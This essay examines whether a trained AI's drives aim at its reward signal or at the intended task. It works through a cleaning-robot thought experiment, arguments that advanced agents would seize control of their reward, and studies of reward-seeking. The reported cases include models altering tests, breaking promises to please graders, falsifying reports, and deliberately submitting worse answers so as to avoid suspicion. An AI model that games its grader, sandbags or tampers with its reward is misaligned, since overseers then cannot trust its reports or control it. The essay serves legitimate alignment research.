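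In *On Valence*, Carruthers defends a related but stronger view, that the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience represents how good or bad something is for the organism's survival and reproduction, rather than being a command such as "more of this!" On this view, the pleasure of a harmful drug misrepresents the drug's value for survival and reproduction. A cleaning robot has no survival or reproduction to represent, so its reward would have to represent whatever training or testing selected the robot for. What the reward was about would then depend on how the dispute about the robot's history was settled.

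### What no observation can rule out

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

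In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the set-up with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, and it is never wrong. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and a computer passes the result to the agent. Cohen says the agent has to learn what to do from this number because nobody has a clear way to turn the instruction "make the world better" into a program for choosing actions.

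Two hypotheses then fit everything the agent has seen. The distant hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the box, and the near one is that its reward is the number that reaches it through the camera. The agent could test them by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the box shows 0.4, the distant hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the near one predicts a reward of 1, which is what the agent gets.

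Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its own reward, with catastrophic results:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the near hypothesis.
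4. It can test the two hypotheses against each other, and both imply that the test is cheap.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two are about whether the agent would succeed, so they don't bear on what it wants. An evidentialist also has no reason to deny that the agent is imaginative or rational. That leaves the ease of running the test and the absence of bias.

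The evidential view gives a reason to deny that the test works. Holding up the card distinguishes between hypotheses about what produces the reward signal, but an evidentialist agent wants to know what has basic value. If it understands cameras, it expects the card to produce a 1 whatever turns out to have basic value. It therefore learns nothing about its goal from the result, just as the informed robot learned nothing from the cloth.

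But if a test can't count against the floor candidate, it can't count against the signal candidate either. The informed robot's confidence in the signal candidate stayed at 10%, and it would have stayed at 90% if it had started there. A robot that started at 90% would value covering the camera at 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.7 for sweeping. It would cover the camera, and it would not regard this as creating misleading evidence. So the evidentialist also has to deny the assumption about bias. The agent must favour the outcome over the signal before it gets any evidence, and evidentialism gives no reason why it would.

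### Where the bias could come from

Limited experience could lead an agent to favor a hypothesis about its task over one about its reward signal. To a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a memory cell that keeps score in a computer. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that how an agent divides up its options is part of what it values. Masha, for example, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. A robot that divided evenings only into those with clean floors and those with dirty ones could not consider the reward signal as a candidate for what it wants.

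This protection lasts only until the robot learns what a cloth does. Many AI systems also acquire a general model of the world before reward training. Such a system can already represent sensors and score-keeping programs, so it needs little more to represent the near hypothesis.

Designers could supply the bias on purpose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes how frustrating it is to protect a reward button from an agent that keeps working against each safeguard, and then describes an alternative that removes the problem. An observation-utility agent judges each plan by its current estimate of what is valuable. If that estimate favours clean floors, a plan to cover the camera scores badly, even though the agent can foresee the high reading that would follow. But the estimate comes from a prior that people have to specify, and a rough specification may not be enough. If the agent recognises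 clean floors only fairly well, the highest-scoring options may be ones that fool its recogniser.

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proposes an agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to wirehead. They define the constraint in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designers don't have to list which actions count as wireheading. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* changes the formalism so that the agent does not perceive its reward and can only estimate it by an experiment, which may take significant resources. For instance, a robot might have to inspect a patch of floor. Reward is no longer a function of what the agent has observed, so a sequence of readings that show a clean floor can't be what the agent wants, though the designers still have to decide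 what the experiment measures.

Evolution may have given people some motives that they did not learn from reward. That would help explain why most people would turn down a life of pressing a reward button. It would also make their refusal poor evidence about a machine that starts without such motives.

Each of these would make an agent behave as if its drive were for the outcome, but none explains why a candidate in the robot's prior is about *floors*. An engineer can name a variable "floor_clean", but the name doesn't establish that the variable is about floors if it only ever follows the reading. For that explanation, the evidentialist has to go back to the theories that appeal to success, history or error correction.

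### Target states, success metrics and notation

Writers on AI alignment sometimes distinguish an agent's target states from its success metric. Target states are the states its actions aim to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. The success metric is the quantity it uses to represent a state's value. An agent usually acquires its target states by learning which ones score well on this metric. Once its designers switch learning off, it may just pursue the targets it already has. An agent that keeps learning must also decide when to try something new, so it needs a common measure for comparing a familiar reward with the chance of a better one.

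A robot can judge states by their reward without aiming at reward, because the metric it uses to judge states is distinct from its target state. Evidentialism adds that the reward signal may be only evidence of the metric. But the unaware robot's sweeping leads to both a clean floor and a clean reading every time, so calling either one the target state assumes an answer about the content of the robot's drive.

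A more radical proposal is that reward numbers have no meaning of their own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to sentences. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. Similarly, they treat reward as notation for a preference ordering over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If each evening counts as a single step, changing the robot's rewards from 1 and 0 to 7 and 2 would leave that preference ordering the same, so the new numbers would mean the same thing as the old ones.

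Some changes to the reward do alter its meaning. If the robot earned an extra point for every patch of floor it cleaned, it could do best by spilling dirt and sweeping it up again. Taking away a point for every patch that became dirty would restore the original ordering. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who wants to beat yesterday's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best strategy is to improve and then get worse, over and over.

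Abel and Ho report a theorem that, in any finite environment of the usual kind, there is some way to divide policies into good and bad that no reward depending only on the latest experience can express. Suppose a robot cleans room A and then room B, using a mop or a broom in each, and its owner cares only that it uses the same tool in both. The mop earns *a*₁ in room A and *b*₁ in room B, and the broom earns *a*₂ and *b*₂. The good policies earn *a*₁ + *b*₁ and *a*₂ + *b*₂, while the bad ones earn *a*₁ + *b*₂ and *a*₂ + *b*₁. The two good totals add up to the same amount as the two bad totals, so the good policies cannot both earn more than the two bad ones. A reward that also depended on the tool used in room A could express the owner's preference.

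If reward is notation for preferences over policies, what the cleaning robot's reward means depends on which policies are available. If the office has no cloth that the robot could use to cover its camera, "1 for a clean floor" and "1 for a clean reading" rank every policy in the same order, so they mean the same thing. Once the robot can cover its camera, the first reward ranks sweeping above covering the camera, while the second ranks them equally, or ranks covering higher if effort counts against a policy. Designers who wanted clean floors but rewarded clean readings have then written down a preference they don't hold.

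An ordering of policies is still less specific than a desire. One robot might rank sweeping above covering the camera because sweeping cleans the floor, and another might do so because cloths leave fluff on its lens. Both prefer sweeping, but only the first cares about the floor. A trained agent's ordering can also differ from the one its reward function expresses. The unaware robot has no preference about covering the camera, even though it learned from a reward that ranks covering the camera at least as high as sweeping.

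## Whether trained AI systems meet the conditions

A clean reading can quiet the cleaning robot's drive and reinforce its behaviour because the robot has an off-switch, reads its own sensor and is still learning. Many trained AI systems lack at least one of these features. If a signal can neither quiet a system's drives nor reinforce its behaviour, the argument that those drives are about the signal doesn't apply.

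### No point of satisfaction

In standard reinforcement learning, no amount of reward counts as enough. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at every step while its sensor reads clean, and each later reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the sensor reads clean forever, the rewards still to come are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. A hundred steps later they are still worth 10, so the robot has as much reason to keep collecting reward as it had at the start.

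Getting what it works for can quiet the drives of a learner built around set points, the levels to which its needs should return. Once a reset had brought the needs of Metoyer's agents to zero, they had no relief to gain until the needs grew again. A pure reward maximiser is more like Olds's rats with hypothalamic electrodes. Whyte's account requires that getting what is desired quiets the desire, so on that account neither the rats nor the maximiser has a basic desire for what it works for. Dretske's and Schroeder's accounts don't require quieting, so they avoid this problem.

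But what training maximises can differ from how the trained system works. A coding model may edit a program until its tests pass and then stop. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models by their "cognitive patterns", computations that particular contexts can activate and that influence a model's actions. A pattern that keeps the model debugging while tests fail is much like a drive, and a report that the tests have passed quiets it. A forged report would probably quiet it too, as the cloth over the lens quiets the robot's drive. But the report is a line of text that the model reads, not the reward.

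### Fixed weights

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Developers usually stop adjusting the weights before release, so nothing that happens in one conversation makes a response more likely in the next. Taken literally, Whyte's condition implies that such a model, like the robot whose engineers switched off its learning, has no basic desires.

A defender of Whyte can read "would reinforce" as a claim about what would happen if training resumed, but that depends on how it resumes. Suppose engineers switch off the robot's learning when cleaning has a value of 0.75 and covering the camera has a value of 0. If they switch it back on with the old sensor, one evening with a covered camera raises the value of covering it to 0.5. If they instead inspect the floors themselves and reward only cleaning, that value stays at 0. They could also reward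 the robot for driving in circles. The frozen robot is the same in all these cases, so nothing inside it determines which outcomes would reinforce its behaviour.

The defender therefore has to say which training they mean, and the obvious choice is the training that produced the robot. That gives a definite answer, but it makes the theory partly historical. It also leaves open how far the training conditions may change. If the original training never included a cloth, the defender has to decide whether adding one would continue that training or begin a new kind.

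"Would quiet" is easier to apply, because we can find out what makes a model stop without restarting training. A model with fixed weights can also adapt within a conversation. If a command works early in a long task, the model may become more likely to use it again later. That might count as short-lived reinforcement, but the reinforcement again comes from text the model has read, such as a message that the command succeeded.

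### A number the model never sees

In many training methods, the reward never reaches the model at all. Suppose a robot either sweeps or spins on the spot, and sweeps with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is a number stored in the robot. After an evening of sweeping, a simple policy-gradient method (one that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly) would update *x* as follows:

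*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *r* × (1 − *p*)

If *x* starts at 0, then *p* is 0.5. A reward of 1 raises *x* to 0.5 and *p* to about 0.62, while a reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward *r* appears only in the training program. After a reward of 1, the robot is more likely to sweep the next evening, but it has no record of the reward.

During training, an automated process called a grader scores a language model's answers, usually after each answer is finished, when there is no activity left for the score to quiet. A model that has never received its score as an input would also have no trained response, such as stopping, if somebody showed it the score halfway through an answer.

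Beliefs about reward are a better candidate. A model may have read about graders, or may find a grading script among its files, and conclude that its answer will score well. That belief could end its efforts even though the reward signal itself never could. Whether the drive is about the signal would then depend on what the belief is about. The fact that the belief ends the model's efforts wouldn't settle this, because a person who stops mopping when they come to believe the floor is clean need not have wanted a belief.

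### Turner on what reward strengthens

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that in policy-gradient methods like the one above, reward shapes the trained policy but doesn't generally become its goal. He used "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The tampering robot makes that choice when it covers its camera and parks, but the abstaining robot, which knows about the cloth and sweeps anyway, does not.

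Turner imagined someone who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations active at those moments, which are about recognising trash, grabbing it and dropping it in the can. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Reward has not strengthened any computation that favours pressing the button for the sake of the resulting training update, so the robot judges the plan by its existing standards, and pressing the button puts no trash in a can. The robot may even have a reason not to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons and it would put away less trash in future.

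Some learning methods are mathematically proven to find the policy with the most reward, but Turner replied that the proofs' assumptions fail in the real world. The proofs assume that the agent explores all its options, and a person does not become an addict merely because a very rewarding drug exists on another continent. He also rejected the inference that an agent selected for high reward must aim at reward. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and most people don't organise their lives around it. If the goal in a training game is always the only red object, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects.

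The red-object example also limits what Turner can conclude. If a clean floor and a clean reading always occur together, selection by itself favours neither as the goal, so his case for the floor has to rest on which computations were available for training to strengthen. Turner also thinks most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

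His argument is mainly a prediction of what a trained agent will do when it learns about the button. It becomes an argument about the content of the agent's desires when combined with the principle that a desire is for whatever the agent's actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. On that principle, if a robot understands the button and leaves it alone, its drive is not for the signal.

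### Byrnes on what preceded the reward

Steve Byrnes reached a similar conclusion about agents that predict the results of their plans and score those results. He describes such an agent as a planner and a simple editor that adjusts the planner's desires. If the planner gave an outcome 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the editor lowers the score of whatever the planner had in mind. The editor does this without any model of what caused the reward, so the planner comes to want what it was thinking about when reward arrived. For people, this includes food and friendship. It can also include the reward signal, but Byrnes expects the signal to compete with many other things, so the agent would have a weak desire to stimulate it directly, which becomes strong mainly after the agent has tried doing so.

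The cleaning robot can illustrate why trying matters. Suppose the robot has two concepts, "the floor is clean" and "the sensor reads clean", each with a weight that starts at 0. It predicts an evening's reward by adding the weights of the concepts it has in mind. Afterwards, each of those weights changes by half the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. To choose a plan, the robot subtracts an effort penalty from the predicted reward, which is 0.3 for sweeping and 0.1 for covering the camera.

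| What the robot had in mind when reward arrived | Weight of "floor" | Weight of "reading" | Score for sweeping | Score for covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The floor on five evenings, then both on one | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Both from the first evening | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both after sweeping and only the reading after covering, many times each | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the robot already predicts the reward well by the time it begins to represent its sensor reading, so "the sensor reads clean" gains almost no weight and the robot doesn't prefer to cover its camera. If it represents both the floor and the reading from the start, the reading gains a small weight, but the robot still sweeps. In the bottom row, draughts or random exploration keep covering the lens. Reward then arrives with a clean reading whether or not the floor is clean. The only weights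 that predict this correctly are 0 for the clean floor and 1 for the clean reading, so the robot now prefers to cover its camera.

Byrnes's account bears on a desire's content as well as on behaviour, because it explains which concept the desire attaches to. But it assumes, without explaining, what the concepts are about. A weight of 0.98 on "the floor is clean" makes the drive about the floor only if that concept is about the floor. To show that it is, Byrnes needs a theory of representation, as Schroeder does.

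### A concept of reward from the start

The strongest reply to Turner is that modern language models are not in the top row of that table, because they have read about graders, scores and the training of AI systems before any reinforcement learning begins. Turner himself conceded in 2025 that he had not understood that this would let models think about reward early in training, and that human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. He now regards the question as an empirical one. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne would add that a sufficiently capable agent doesn't have to discover tampering by accident, since it can foresee what tampering would do and test the idea with little effort.

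Which strategies appear first in training may matter as much as which is best. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a strategy that is common at the start is practised more and so becomes more common. This supports Turner's view if thoughts about the task appear before thoughts about the grader, and his critics' view if the order is reversed.

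Reward-seeking may also be more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning is more diverse, as *Physics of RL* hypothesizes. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly across its tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 100 attempts' worth of practice if there are 10 tasks, but only one if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards is useful on every task, so if practice on one task carries over to others, this skill can benefit from all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

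The hypothesis comes from a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both kinds of attempt can eventually become perfect. On a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out more effective or improves faster. With enough variety of tasks, it can dominate even if it is very rare at first. These results depend on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skill. One commenter observed that arithmetic also generalises across tasks without being reward-seeking. A tendency to do what the user means would generalise too, and variety should favour it just as much if the graders are accurate.

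These predictions concern how common a behaviour or way of reasoning becomes, but on a historical theory they also affect what a drive is about. A robot trained only on floors might have a drive for clean floors. If a single drive guides its work on floors, shelves and flower beds, its successes have no particular outcome in common. They share a high reward and, if the grader is accurate, a task done as intended. If the grader makes mistakes, all rewarded attempts share only the high reward. Varied training with unreliable graders therefore strengthens the case that the drive is about its reward signal.

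The reason a trait spreads during training matters here, because a trait can spread without helping. Counting how often the trait appears doesn't reveal that reason. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. The selection part of the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. For example, suppose half of a model's attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average success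 rate is 0.5. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success, the share that mentioned the grader would rise by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The rise would be the same whether mentioning the grader caused the extra successes or merely tended to occur in attempts that were better for other reasons.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this in a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action. Traits that correlated with that quality became more common, although they were not in the reward function, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A rise in thoughts about reward during training is therefore not enough to show that training selected those thoughts for their effects, which is what a historical theory of content requires.

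### Teaching a model what its grader wants

An aligned model and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, so their ordinary behaviour doesn't distinguish them, just as the unaware robot's sweeping doesn't reveal what it wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred the opposite style, and the other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy read about 4,600 documents on the grader and about 4,600 on the users. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour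 to imitate.

Both copies then wrote code. If the copy whose grader liked a style used it 80% of the time, and the copy whose grader disliked it used it 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the users. The preferences had to be opposed because models guess what one party wants from what another wants. In an earlier version with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would agree with the law, and adopted it.

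The researchers mainly studied OpenAI's o3, at four checkpoints in a training run for capabilities without safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 modified models, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's lead over each of the other parties grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps among the other parties changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

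A further test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to complete its work. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
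| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion, rather than honesty, raised the odds of a broken promise about 2 times for the early checkpoint and about 68 times for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at roughly the higher rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which lowered that rate. A second evaluation, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

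This is close to the test that success semantics proposes. The experimenters fix the model's beliefs and ask whose wishes its actions would fulfil if those beliefs were true. They avoid defining belief and desire in terms of each other by taking the content of the beliefs from language, since the documents are in English and the model can answer questions about them. Teaching a model something new might also settle a question that had no answer before, as teaching the unaware robot about the cloth might. But the early and late checkpoints were taught the same things, so the difference between them probably reflects the effect of the reinforcement learning in between.

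So the result bears on content, but it doesn't show that o3's drives were about a reward number. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This includes models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal. *Physics of RL* leaves open whether a reward-seeker is thinking about what the grader wants, what will change its weights or a number at some place in memory. These differ as much as the robot wanting its caretaker's approval differs from it wanting a clean reading. A model that breaks a promise in order to please its grader might not want a high score that the grader hadn't given.

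The model may not always have been choosing between two parties. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones. The researchers examined several such explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rising gap. Their method also worked on most tests with models they had trained to please one party, though a model trained to please users sometimes still favoured the grader.

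The finding comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That fits Turner's view that the outcome depends on the details of training. The effect could also be missing because the documents failed to change Olmo's beliefs in a way that affected its coding, a problem that Højmark and colleagues had to work around in their own models.

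### Models that can influence their own score

Africa and Ting's summary-writing model was rewarded according to the grades it gave itself, and it learned to give high grades to poor summaries. The update strengthened high grades regardless of what the model represented, much as it strengthened covering the camera in the signal-quieted robot. The inflated grades are therefore evidence about the model's behaviour, but they don't show that it wanted reward.

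Redwood Research trained two other models on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests, and both learned to alter the tests. To check whether this too was a narrow habit, Højmark and colleagues gave both models the same documents about graders and other parties as before. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that altered tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than altering tests. These results are relevant to content because the models' actions followed their beliefs about the grader.

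Other experiments test whether such training changes how a model behaves on other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on overt cheating misbehaved more often on prompts unlike their training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* follows a similar design, using programming-contest problems in an environment that the experimenters deliberately left open to cheating. If misbehaviour spreads to tasks unrelated to scores, that shows an effect of the training, but not whether the model originally cheated for the sake of reward. It may even suggest that the model learned something broader, such as a readiness to break rules.

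A model that deliberately scores below the maximum is harder to describe as a simple reward maximiser. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic recorded a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". By the desire principle, that action would have served a desire to do well without getting caught, not a desire for the highest possible score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the o3 work, describes a simpler case. A user asked for a random odd number while a stray note described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4. One answer like this could have come from treating the note as an instruction, so the o3 result is more informative because it rests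 on a controlled comparison between opposite beliefs.

Anthropic's work on internal representations gives more direct evidence about content than cheating does. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. That awareness could be a hitchhiking trait, one that accompanies rewarded behaviour without contributing to it. In Claude Fable 5, however, Anthropic also suppressed the model's representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, so the representation had helped the model earn reward. The model could still have represented the grader as a means to something else, just as a student might think about the examiner to work out what a question requires,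 rather than only to get a high mark.
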